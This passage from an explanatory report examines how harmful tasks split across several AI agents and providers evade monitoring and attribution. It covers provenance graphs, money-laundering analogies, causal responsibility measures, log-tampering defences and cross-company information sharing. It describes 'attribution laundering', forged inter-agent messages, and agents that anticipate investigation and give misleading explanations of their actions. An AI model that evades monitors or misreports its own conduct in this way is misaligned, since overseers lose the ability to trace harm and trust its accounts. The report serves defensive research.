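| delegates_to | An agent or decision to another agent | The orchestrator gives the page-building agent a task |
| sends_to | An output or action to another agent's input | The page-building agent passes the page to the publishing agent |
| invokes | An action to a tool | The publishing agent uses a web-hosting tool |
| writes_to | An action or output to memory or a file | The orchestrator saves the contact list |
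| reads_from | Context or reasoning to long-term memory | The orchestrator looks up the receiving account |
| influences | One step in a job to a later step | The account number affects what goes on the page |

An auditor finds a suspicious point, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the path against a rule. Li and colleagues tried this on four staged attacks. In one, a planning agent directed two others, and an attacker altered the message to one of them. The graph showed that the goal that agent received did not match the one the planner had set, and that the altered instructions spread to the third agent.

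These are demonstrations without precision or recall figures, and Li and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the logs. Their rules also mostly check for an agent that departs from what its user wanted, perhaps because it trusted a forged message, but in a split task the agents do exactly what the user wants. Unless the orchestrator's instructions mention the harmful goal, the graph could contain every hand-off without breaking a rule.

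Another team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do. They identify several gaps that affect tracing:

- Systems record different things in different formats, which makes their records hard to combine.
- None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests a complete chain, from the information an agent reads to the changes it makes in the outside world.
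- Few of the works deal specifically with links between several agents.
- The descriptions of the recording systems do not establish that their logs are protected against later changes.

The survey also separates links that software can record from links that somebody has to infer. A log can record that an agent received a message, but finding out whether the result depended on that message takes further work, such as running the job again without it. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model may cite a document it did not use. Even careful human annotators can draw different but defensible graphs of the same job, so researchers have not settled how to score a reconstruction.

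### Why an organiser might leave a trail

An organiser who splits a task usually needs the results back, just as a launderer needs the money back. Somebody has to combine the pieces, such as a contact list, a letter and a payment page, and later pieces often build on earlier ones. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, software around the model combined results from many sessions.

Copied text could reveal some of these connections. The BOSSAI operator took one agent's output and pasted it into another. If both agents had run at the same provider, that provider would have held the same passage twice, once as an output and once as an input. Distinctive details, such as an account number or a web address, could make copied text easier to trace from one agent to another.

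Copied text can indicate the direction of a link between sessions, which the grouping by meaning in Brown and colleagues' monitor does not. If a long passage appears first in one session's output and then in another's input, this suggests that the text passed from the first session to the second, and an investigator can follow that link backwards.

A provider can also read what each agent produced, which gives it evidence that a bank lacks. It might start from a suspicious letter and search for earlier sessions that produced the same phrases or names.

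### Why work does not flow like money

The comparison fails first because money is conserved. In the example above, the collector could receive $17,700 of marked money only because the middle accounts had given it up. An agent that hands over a contact list still has the list, and the principal can use it in many frauds. If $9,000 vanishes from a bank's records, the accounts do not balance and somebody can ask where it went, but copying a contact list out of a provider's records leaves no such gap.

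Money is also easy to count, so the marked-money method can work out what share of an account's income came from the source. There is no obvious way to do this for work. Suppose the contact list has 3,000 words, the letter has 300, and the details of the receiving account have 10. Measured by length, the account details make up 0.3% of the fraud, far below any sensible threshold, even though the principal would receive nothing without them.

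The rule for mixing, which assumes that money leaves an account in the same proportions in which it arrived, fails for a similar reason. That assumption is reasonable for money because dollars are interchangeable, but an agent that has read ten documents may rely on all of them, on one, or on none.

Wang and colleagues note in their survey that agents may also paraphrase a piece of evidence, combine it with others or compress it into memory before using it. Software that looks for identical text would miss the connection between the evidence and its later use, even when nobody was trying to hide anything.

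Information can also leave the record permanently. In the original invoice fraud, the providers' records omit both ends of the scatter-gather, the principal who hands out the work and the private computer where the pieces come together. Launderers can take money out of the record by withdrawing cash, but large amounts of cash are awkward to use, and the bank must report a large deposit when the money comes back, whereas a contact list never has to return to the record.

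Finally, honest orchestrators make the same shape. Few bank customers have a reason to send money through several people to one account, but dividing a job among subagents is routine. The effect on precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)},$$

where π is the share of jobs that are harmful, *r* is recall, and *f* is the false-positive rate. Suppose that one job in 10,000 is harmful. If every harmful job has the scatter-gather shape and so do half of the honest ones, only about one flagged job in 5,000 is harmful. To catch 80% of harmful jobs and be right half the time, a provider could wrongly flag only about one honest job in 12,500.

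A provider could try to remove the obviously honest jobs first. Tariq and colleagues similarly excluded certain types of transaction and accounts with unusually many transactions or counterparties, which are often legitimate businesses. On the higher-crime dataset, this raised recall from 0.45 to 0.71 for the longest list of suspects. But a criminal might use a busy, legitimate AI service, and a provider that excluded the service would exclude the criminal's job too.

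These objections apply more to searching for unknown split tasks than to tracing a known one. An investigator who already has the fraudulent payment page does not need to pick it out from millions of legitimate jobs. Provider Two's records should link the page to the session that produced it and the customer who ordered it. They would not lead to the contact list or the letter, because they contain no reference to either.

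In this fraud, the payments probably offer a better trail than the work. The victim's money has to reach an account that the principal can use, and the bank can follow it there. A principal who only wants to steal information, as the GTG-1002 hackers apparently did, leaves no such trail.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

Providers could resolve much of this disagreement by studying their own traffic. They could start by counting how often honest jobs form a scatter-gather, especially one that spans several accounts. Orchestrators commonly produce this pattern within one account, but unrelated accounts may exchange long passages of text much less often.

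That difference could decide whether the method is usable. Suppose again that one job in 10,000 is harmful and that a search catches 80% of them. If it wrongly flags one honest job in 100, fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, about 44% are correct, enough to give a human reviewer worthwhile leads.

Providers could also examine confirmed split tasks and measure how many results from one session reappeared in another, linking the two. If principals nearly always combine the pieces elsewhere, better software will not help much, because there will be few such links to find. Confirmed cases probably overstate how often links survive, since providers are more likely to discover the tasks that leave them.

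To test how well software reconstructs hand-offs between agents, researchers need jobs whose true structure they already know. A provider could run such jobs among ordinary traffic, hide the record of who passed what to whom from the software, and count how many links it recovers and how many false ones it reports. The jobs should include normal summarising, and researchers should rerun some of them with a piece removed to check whether the result depended on it.

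The most informative experiment would compare two monitors on the same traffic and at the same false-positive rate, only one of which has the links between sessions. Both should have the content of the requests and the account details. Deprez and colleagues' results suggest that the shape of the links may add little by itself, but it could still help in combination with other evidence. If the links don't help catch more split tasks, a provider has little reason to look for links routinely, though it might still keep the records to trace a harm that someone reports.

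## Who caused the harm when no single agent was necessary

After reconstructing every hand-off in a chain, an investigator still has to decide which agents caused the harm. The usual method is to ask what would have happened without each agent. This can mislead when several agents did the same job, because the harm needed at least one of them but would still have happened if any single one had been absent.

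### The but-for test and where it fails

Courts in Britain, the United States and the Commonwealth mostly start with the but-for test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, a court asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's act. The test works well for the original invoice fraud, in which three agents supplied a contact list, a payment letter and a payment page. If any one agent had not done its part, the customer would not have paid, so each was a but-for cause.

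Now suppose the principal asks agents A and B for contact lists and merges them, and the customer who later pays is on both lists. Without A's list, the customer would still have received the letter because of B's, and vice versa. By the but-for test, neither agent caused the customer to receive it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

The test also fails in cases of pre-emption, such as when the principal uses A's list and keeps B's unopened as a spare. Only A's list played any part in the fraud, but the test clears A as well as B, because the principal would otherwise have opened the spare.

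Courts do not excuse wrongdoers just because no single one of them was necessary for the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm, both are liable. If three people acted and any two would have been enough, all three are liable. In a pre-emption case, only the person whose act took effect is liable. Judges have been flexible outside cases of wrongdoing too. Pointon, Thompson and Soar (2021) explain in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* that, in a 2021 test case on insurance for business losses during the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK Supreme Court rejected the but-for approach that the insurers wanted.

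Courts are more lenient about failures to act. In the invoice fraud, the providers could have found the mismatch between the letter and the account only if both had shared their records, so each could argue that sharing its own records would have changed nothing without the other's. Even if the law required both to share, most courts would probably hold neither liable for the loss.

### Holding some facts fixed

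The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 that handles both problems. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. An event *X* is a cause of a harm φ if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* and φ both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, *W*, such that φ would not have happened if *X* had been different and the facts in *W* had stayed as they were.
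3. *X* contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as the cause of a fire.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi,$$

where $x'$ is the changed value of *X*, and *w* stands for what actually happened. If *W* is empty, this is the but-for test.

In the pre-emption case, the investigator holds fixed that the principal never opened B's list. If A's list is then removed, no letter goes out, so A's list is a cause. No fact about what happened, if held fixed, makes sending a letter depend on B's list in the same way, so B's list is not a cause.

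If the principal merged the lists, holding facts fixed does not help, because the principal used both. Under the 2015 definition, the two lists together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". Under the 2001 definition, each list is a cause by itself, because the investigator may imagine that the other agent had supplied nothing.

Halpern admits that there is no convincing way to prove a definition of causation right, only to show that it is useful. The choice of definition can greatly affect how much responsibility each agent is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) corrected two claimed shortcomings of the 2015 definition. In experiments with a card game, the maximum total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to calculate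 them.

### Degrees of responsibility

Calling somebody a cause does not show how much they mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make this act decisive. For the merged lists, *k* is 1, because A's list becomes decisive once B's is gone. Each agent therefore has a degree of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has a degree of 1.

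An organiser who uses more interchangeable agents can therefore reduce each agent's degree of responsibility, but not to zero. If ten agents supply the same name, each has a degree of 1/10. The degrees need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide a bill. In the original invoice fraud, all three agents did something necessary, so each has a degree of 1 and the total is 3.

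### A record that the suspects cannot write

These definitions assume that the investigator already knows how one event depended on another. With AI agents, that knowledge has to come from records, and *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the suspects produce those records. It uses "attribution laundering" to mean spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. It also assumes that agents may expect an investigation and give misleading reasons for their actions, and that someone who controls part of the logging system may omit entries.

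HANSARD is a design for recording and investigating systems of agents, not a working product. It would operate as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the deployer signs and publishes a "readiness profile". This lists the channels that the system will record, the known channels that it will not, and how long the deployer will keep the records. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody ever planned to collect.
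2. Software outside the agents' control records five kinds of event: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations of a task. An agent can do very little without triggering one of them.
3. The software numbers the entries on each channel, links them by hashes and continuously publishes a code that summarises the log. If somebody leaves out entry 41, the gap appears when entry 42 arrives.
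4. The entries form a provenance graph. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour goes into the graph as a document, but it does not count as evidence of a cause.
5. After a harm, investigators rerun the job with one or more agents suppressed and measure how often the harm still occurs.

Numbering reveals deleted entries that the signed records described earlier can miss, but only on channels that the system records.

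The record can also raise alarms while the agents are working. One alarm goes off before an important action that depends on interchangeable agents, none of which is necessary on its own. The system can then hold the action until a person approves it. But companies often run duplicate agents so that a service keeps running if one fails, and this looks just like laundering. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen threshold would either overwhelm staff with alerts or never trigger one.

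For a rerun, the investigators need the version of each model, its settings, the random seed (the number that starts off its random choices) and every tool's response. The recorded responses stand in for the real tools, so a rerun does not, for instance, publish a second payment page. If *S* is a set of agents, the effect of suppressing them is

$$v(S) = P(\text{harm}) - P(\text{harm} \mid S \text{ suppressed}).$$

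The remaining agents can react and may make up for the missing ones. If the harm occurs in 98% of normal reruns and 8% of reruns without agent A, the effect of A is 0.90.

### Three chains compared

The effect of a single agent is close to zero whenever another could have replaced it. Sardianos and colleagues therefore compare the effect of suppressing all the agents at once with the sum of the effects of suppressing them one at a time. They call the result the synergy residual:

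$$\rho = \frac{v(\text{all}) - \sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}.$$

It can be at most 1 and has no lower limit. It applies only if suppressing all the agents would make the harm less likely.

HANSARD also divides the total effect among the agents using Shapley values, a method from game theory. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies this method to responsibility. The investigator imagines suppressing the agents one after another, in every possible order. Each agent's share is the average further reduction in harm from suppressing it. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the total effect.

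The table works through three simple chains in which the harm was certain as long as every necessary job got done, and impossible otherwise.

| Chain | Effect of suppressing each agent alone | Effect of suppressing all | Synergy residual | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, either of which was enough | 0, 0 | 1 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A pipeline of three necessary steps | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | (1 − 3) / 1 = −2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
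| A necessary orchestrator and two workers, either of which was enough | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The residual of 1 for the two redundant agents shows that the lack of a but-for cause is not evidence that they did nothing. An organiser who adds more interchangeable agents pushes their individual effects towards zero but keeps the residual high, which makes the redundancy visible. In the pipeline, each of the three agents could have prevented the whole harm by stopping, so summing their individual effects counts the same harm three times and makes the residual negative.

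The residual fails to register the redundancy in the chain with an orchestrator. The two workers are as redundant as the two agents in the table's first row, yet the residual is 0, the same as for one agent acting alone. In all-or-nothing cases like these, the residual equals 1 minus the number of individually necessary agents, so one necessary agent is enough to hide any amount of redundancy among the others. This could be common in split tasks, since a chain with an orchestrator can seldom do without it. An investigator could avoid the problem by leaving the orchestrator running and calculating the residual for the workers alone, which gives 1. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in chains with both necessary and redundant agents.

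HANSARD also searches for individual causes using Halpern's 2015 method, which holds recorded events fixed during the reruns. This can identify A's list as the cause if the principal never opened B's. If the principal merged the lists, it cannot single out either agent, so the residual is most useful in that case. The search stops after a set number of fixed events. If it finds nothing, the investigator may report only that no cause was found within that limit, not that an agent is innocent.

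### Causes that are not at fault

The pipeline is the chain most like the original invoice fraud. The principal who organised the fraud and all three agents were necessary, so each is a cause by every definition above, although none of the agents had the information to recognise the fraud. Even a perfect causal analysis would therefore put the principal and the unwitting agents in the same category, and something other than causation has to separate them.

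Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could expect to have, given what it knew before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if one in 10,000 requests for a contact list leads to fraud and the agent has no other clue, its degree of blame is 0.0001. The principal, who knows the plan, has a degree of blame of 1. This measure leaves out intentions, and Chockler and Halpern add that courts may care more about what a party should have known than about what it did know.

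HANSARD reports causes, responsibility and accountability separately. Accountability passes from an agent to the principal it acted for, and depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened. Each stage requires stronger evidence than the last. A sealed log from one recorder supports only a description of events. To claim a cause, investigators also need reruns, and to name a principal, they need confirmation from an independent recorder in another organisation as well.

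Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a court can convict the principal even if the agents knew nothing of the crime. A later, deliberate act by someone else can also break the legal chain between an earlier act and the harm. Because the principal personally sent the fraudulent letters after the agents had finished, a company that supplied one of the pieces could argue that it did not legally cause the loss, even if its piece was necessary.

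In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) built and tested software that makes a similar separation. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. Each also has registered duties, such as checking another agent's work. After a harm, the software reports which duties applied to an agent, whether the agent breached them and whether the breach made a difference. It labels an agent a "conduit" if the agent faithfully passed on what it received.

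The separation protects innocent agents from manipulation by dishonest ones. Du and Chen show that dishonest agents can make an innocent one a genuine but-for cause of harm by making their own harmful behaviour depend on its message. They prove that Audita would report the innocent agent as involved but never as culpable, if the agent kept to its duties, nobody stole a signing key, and the record and reruns were reliable.

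In tests on simulated factory accidents modelled on 42 public records of accidents with robots, Audita assigned responsibility correctly in all five types of accident, with 300 variations of each. This score is less impressive because the benchmark and the software share the same theory of causation. The comparison with other methods is more informative. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita named nobody, while language models given the logs named a culprit every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. This is a reason for caution about asking a chatbot to determine fault from a log.

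Du and Chen also tested teams of language models that made mistakes on school maths problems. The total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not have the answers to the problems.

Changing only the standard for judging duties, while keeping the causal facts the same, reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. An organisation's rules for its agents can therefore affect the verdict more than any measurement of causes. In the invoice fraud, no agent breached an obvious duty, so Audita would probably report that three agents were involved and none was culpable. It could report on the principal only if the principal's instructions were also in the record.

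### Whether a rerun is good evidence

A rerun is useful only if it behaves like the original job, but Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that language models hosted by a provider can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah's software therefore reruns a job many times from a chosen step and reports a range of uncertainty.

Rerunning from a harmless early step also reruns every later step, and those may go differently, so the early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which rerunning still changes the outcome. When a support agent is tricked into issuing a refund, that step is the decision to refund, not the tool call that paid the money. Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

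A saved copy of a job can also be less complete than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 jobs partway through and restored them. A fixed script chose the actions in place of a language model, and the tools failed at random. The restored copies had the same hashes as the originals, but 9 of the 24 diverged from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time.

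The copies had left out one detail, the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp started every copy of a given job from the same position, so the copies agreed with one another, and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. Once they restored the position that the original run had reached, all 24 jobs matched the originals. The final results had been the same even before this correction, so the experiment does not show that a faulty copy would lead investigators to the wrong agent, but it does show that they need to compare a rerun with the original before relying on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the existing methods they examined, including Shah's, reports how closely its reruns match the original.

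Variation also makes the synergy residual harder to interpret. Suppose each of two interchangeable agents independently succeeds in 90% of runs. The harm then occurs in 99% of runs with both agents and 90% with one, so each has an effect of 0.09. The residual falls from 1 to (0.99 − 0.18) / 0.99, or about 0.82, though the agents are as interchangeable as before. If a provider has updated its model since the harm, a rerun may test a different system. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should make no claim about causes in that case.

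A rerun cannot include an influence that nobody recorded, such as the text that the BOSSAI operator copied between agents by hand. HANSARD also relies on the deployer to install the recorders, and it assumes a human principal who supplied only a general goal. An organiser who runs the orchestrator personally has no reason to install them. The design is therefore better suited to helping companies investigate their own systems than to pursuing someone who split a task on purpose. Nobody has yet tested it at scale or worked out whether recording at all five points would be affordable.

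### How people assign responsibility

Even a reliable measurement might not match what a judge or jury thinks is fair. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reported that the degree of responsibility roughly captures how people allocate responsibility. However, Sardianos and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Saxena and others in which no formal measure consistently agreed with people's judgements. This is one reason HANSARD is meant to supply evidence and measurements but not verdicts.

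People seem to consider factors that the formulas leave out. In an experiment described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI system, one of which told the other to hack bank accounts for profit. When the party carrying out the hack had little agency, participants saw the human as the greater cause, whether the human had given the order or followed it. When that party had more agency, participants put more of the blame on it, whether it was the human or the AI. If the order and the hack were both necessary, the formula 1/(1+*k*) would give both parties the same degree in every version.

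*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses a ranking closer to legal thinking. People who caused harm on purpose rank highest, followed by people who caused it unintentionally, ordered by whether they had a duty to prevent it, the ability to prevent it, or both. The principal in the invoice fraud clearly belongs at the top. Each provider's rank depends on its duties and on whether it could have recognised the fraud from the records it held.

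## Whether anyone can see a chain that crosses companies

In the invoice fraud, Provider One had the letter and Provider Two had the account details. A better monitor at either company would not have helped, because each company had only half of the evidence.

A chain can also cross businesses that do not sell AI. A web host stores the payment page, an email service carries the letters and a bank receives the money. An investigator tracing such a chain needs these companies to combine their information, as banks have long had to do.

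### How banks share suspicions

A launderer can use a different bank for each step. Countries therefore have a financial intelligence unit, a national office that receives suspicious activity reports from all the banks and can connect two reports that looked minor separately. The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), is part of the Treasury and gives law enforcement agencies access to the reports. Banks need only a suspicion to file a report, and they file in secret so that the launderer gets no warning to move the money.

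Banks seldom learn whether their reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that most law enforcement agencies did not track how they used the reports, so FinCEN could not give banks full feedback. The Department of Justice has since acted on both of GAO's recommendations, and its next annual report contained more statistics. AI providers that reported suspicions to a central office would also need to learn which reports uncovered real crimes, so that they could tell how well their monitors work.

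Banks in the United States can also talk to one another directly. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered financial institutions from liability when they voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. In June 2026, FinCEN issued guidance that this covers suspected fraud too. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what a bank may now do:

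- It may share on a suspicion of fraud alone, without identifying any criminal proceeds.
- It may share in real time, by phone or through an electronic platform.
- It may share with a bank that has no known connection to the customer or the payment.
- It may discuss filing a joint suspicious activity report, but may not disclose a report that it has already filed.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives examples of what banks might exchange, including internet addresses, security camera footage and signs such as a new payee followed by a large transfer. In the invoice fraud, the victim's bank might notice that last sign and ask the receiving bank about its customer.

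The legal protection may be weaker than the guidance suggests. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, who points out that the statute mentions money laundering but not fraud, and that no court has tested the protection. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. In any case, section 314(b) protects only financial institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, so Provider One and Provider Two could not rely on it.

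### Searching two banks' records without pooling them

Phone calls between banks work when somebody already has a suspicion. To find unknown schemes, banks would have to compare their records in bulk, which privacy law and commercial rivalry discourage. Tian and colleagues designed a search for scatter-gathers that lets two banks keep their records separate. When the money moves from Bank A to Bank B, the search works as follows:

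1. Bank A takes each of its accounts in turn and follows the money outwards through its own records. It lists every payment to Bank B that it reaches along the way.
2. Bank B works backwards. For each of its accounts, it lists the payments from Bank A that could have fed that account.
3. Both banks use the same formulas to turn each list into a set of short codes. The more similar two lists are, the more of their codes are likely to match.
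4. Bank A enters its codes into Bloom filters and sends these to Bank B. A Bloom filter is a row of zeros and ones that anyone can use to check whether a code is probably present, but it does not list the codes.
5. Bank B checks its own codes against the filters. If enough of an account's codes match, the account is a suspected collector.
6. Bank B sends back the matching codes, and Bank A looks up which of its accounts produced them. That account is the suspected source. Each bank then finds the accounts in the middle from its own records.

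The method depends on the fact that a source and its collector have nearly the same list of crossing payments. For a source's list *S* and a collector's list *D*, the similarity is

$$J(S, D) = \frac{|S \cap D|}{|S \cup D|},$$

the number of payments on both lists divided by the number on either. Suppose a source at Bank A sends money through five mules, whose five payments to Bank B all end up with one collector. The collector also receives one unrelated payment from Bank A. The lists share five payments out of six, so the similarity is 0.83. Another customer of Bank B might have five incoming payments, only one of which is on the source's list. That similarity is one in nine, or 0.11.

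A simple code matches with a probability equal to the similarity. Tian and colleagues join two simple codes into one, which squares that probability. The collector's joined codes then match about 69% of the time and the other customer's match about 1% of the time, so a chance overlap is much less likely to look like laundering.

Both banks already know about every payment between them, because each has to record the sender and the recipient. Bank B learns only which of those payments may lead back to a single account at Bank A. However, a Bloom filter does not encrypt its contents, so Bank B could invent a combination of payments, compute its codes and test whether Bank A's filters contain them. Bank B could then learn about customers who had not come up as matches.

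Tian and colleagues compared the search with methods that had both banks' records in one place. They used simulated data with 100,000 accounts, split either evenly or three to one between the banks.

| Method | Records | Even split: precision | Even split: recall | Uneven split: precision | Uneven split: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked money | Pooled | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Best neural network | Pooled | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
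| Two-bank search | Separate | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The two-bank search did about as well as the best pooled method, and better than tracing marked money through the pooled records. This does not show that detection works as well when banks keep their records apart. The two-bank search ignores lists below a minimum length, which ranged from four to seven payments depending on the test, and some of its advantage in precision may come from that rule. Guilty accounts were also unrealistically common in these simulations, at about one in ten.

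The search takes little time and transfers little data. Even on larger datasets, with five to seven million payments, each bank's computation took less than four minutes, and each bank sent the other about 75 megabytes.

AI providers would struggle to copy this method because they have no equivalent of the crossing payment, a single event that both companies record. The closest equivalent is text copied from one company's agent into another's, which the two companies might find by comparing codes. In the invoice fraud, no text passes between the two providers. Even if some did, a task split into three pieces would fall below the minimum length Tian and colleagues used.

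Customer details may be easier to compare than content. Two providers could compare coded phone or payment card numbers to find the customers they share, without revealing the rest. But many honest people subscribe to two AI services, so a shared customer would be worth a closer look only if one of the providers already suspected something.

### What central-bank trials found

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested larger versions of the idea. Its Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated payments in several countries, hid complex laundering schemes among them and compared four ways for banks to cooperate. Two of these use federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned.

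| Design | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of data in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One pool for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
| No pool, with federated learning between banks | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The reductions are relative to a single bank using fixed rules, so they include the benefits of both better software and cooperation. Machine learning cut false positives by about 40% even when each bank worked alone. The design without a pool cut them by no more than that, although it found twice as many launderers as a single bank with fixed rules. It also tended to miss the links between launderers at different banks, which an investigator needs to trace a chain.

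The researchers had hoped to use homomorphic encryption in the trial, which allows a computer to analyse data without decrypting them, but the encrypted payments were too large to process. They instead encrypted only the sensitive identifiers and added random noise to the rest. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that data protected this way may still be traceable to individuals, and that a central pool of data would attract organised criminals, corrupt insiders and hostile states.

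*Project Hertha*, a later trial by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, shows that a wide view alone is not enough. A payment system handles transfers between many banks but has fewer details about each customer than the banks do. On simulated data, the payment system alone identified 39% of the illicit accounts and the banks alone identified 44%. When the banks also used the payment system's warnings, they found 12% more illicit accounts than before, and 26% more when the schemes were of a kind absent from the software's training data. The best results depended on confirmed past cases and continuous feedback from the banks.

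Both trials used simulated crimes, so the figures are weak evidence of how many launderers a real system would catch. The BIS Innovation Hub launched a second phase of *Project Aurora* in July 2025, in which it plans to run real-world trials, but it has posted no results yet.

### What AI companies tell one another

AI companies mostly share information by choice, most publicly in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own services. It also passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. A report published in September can help another provider recognise a method, but it comes too late to stop a task that began in December.

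AI companies exchange information faster, and in private, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that the Forum plans to invite other AI companies to take part.

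The agreement lets a member share the profile of a possible attacker before any harm has occurred. But it focuses on attacks against the models themselves and on risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons. The invoice fraud would probably fall outside it, because an agent that builds a payment page for a fraudster is working normally and the loss is small by comparison.

Commercial interest may have widened the exchange of information. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a think-tank brief. These attempts involve many accounts and directly harm the companies that would have to look for them. A provider has less to gain from helping a rival investigate a fraud against another company's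 customer.

Other channels are still being planned. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August. The US government's AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies could exchange warnings about AI security. Cybersecurity Dive says it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry.

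### What the law makes them report

AI reporting duties generally begin with an incident. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

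These laws have high thresholds. California's, for example, usually requires death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A $100,000 invoice fraud falls far below that threshold. Even the GTG-1002 espionage campaign might not have qualified, since Anthropic reported no injuries and no damage on that scale.

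The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends a narrow reporting duty. It argues that broad definitions would bring the authorities so many reports that important ones would be missed, so near-misses and worrying signs belong in voluntary channels. It adds that companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Both concerns are reasonable, though the Forum's members are the companies that a broader duty would burden. Under these laws, a provider that suspects it has seen part of a crime may report it but does not have to, so AI has no counterpart to the suspicious activity report.

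The Australian government has commissioned the most direct study of agents that work across company boundaries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide such systems into three tiers according to who can make rules for them:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
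- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

For each risk, the framework identifies who can act and notes when nobody can. This helps a company decide whether to let its agents deal with strangers. But the framework imposes no duties, and it explicitly excludes cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Someone who deliberately splits a harmful task is likely to be such a principal, so the framework offers little guidance on tracing them.

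### Three ways to join the pieces

AI providers could adapt each of the methods that banks use. They could report their suspicions to a central body, like a financial intelligence unit. They could share them directly with each other under legal protection, as banks do under section 314(b). Or they could search their records jointly without pooling them, as in the two-bank search.

| | Central reporting body | Direct sharing | Joint computation |
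|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because staff must write, file and read each report | Fast once somebody has a suspicion | Fast to run, but slow to agree on and set up |
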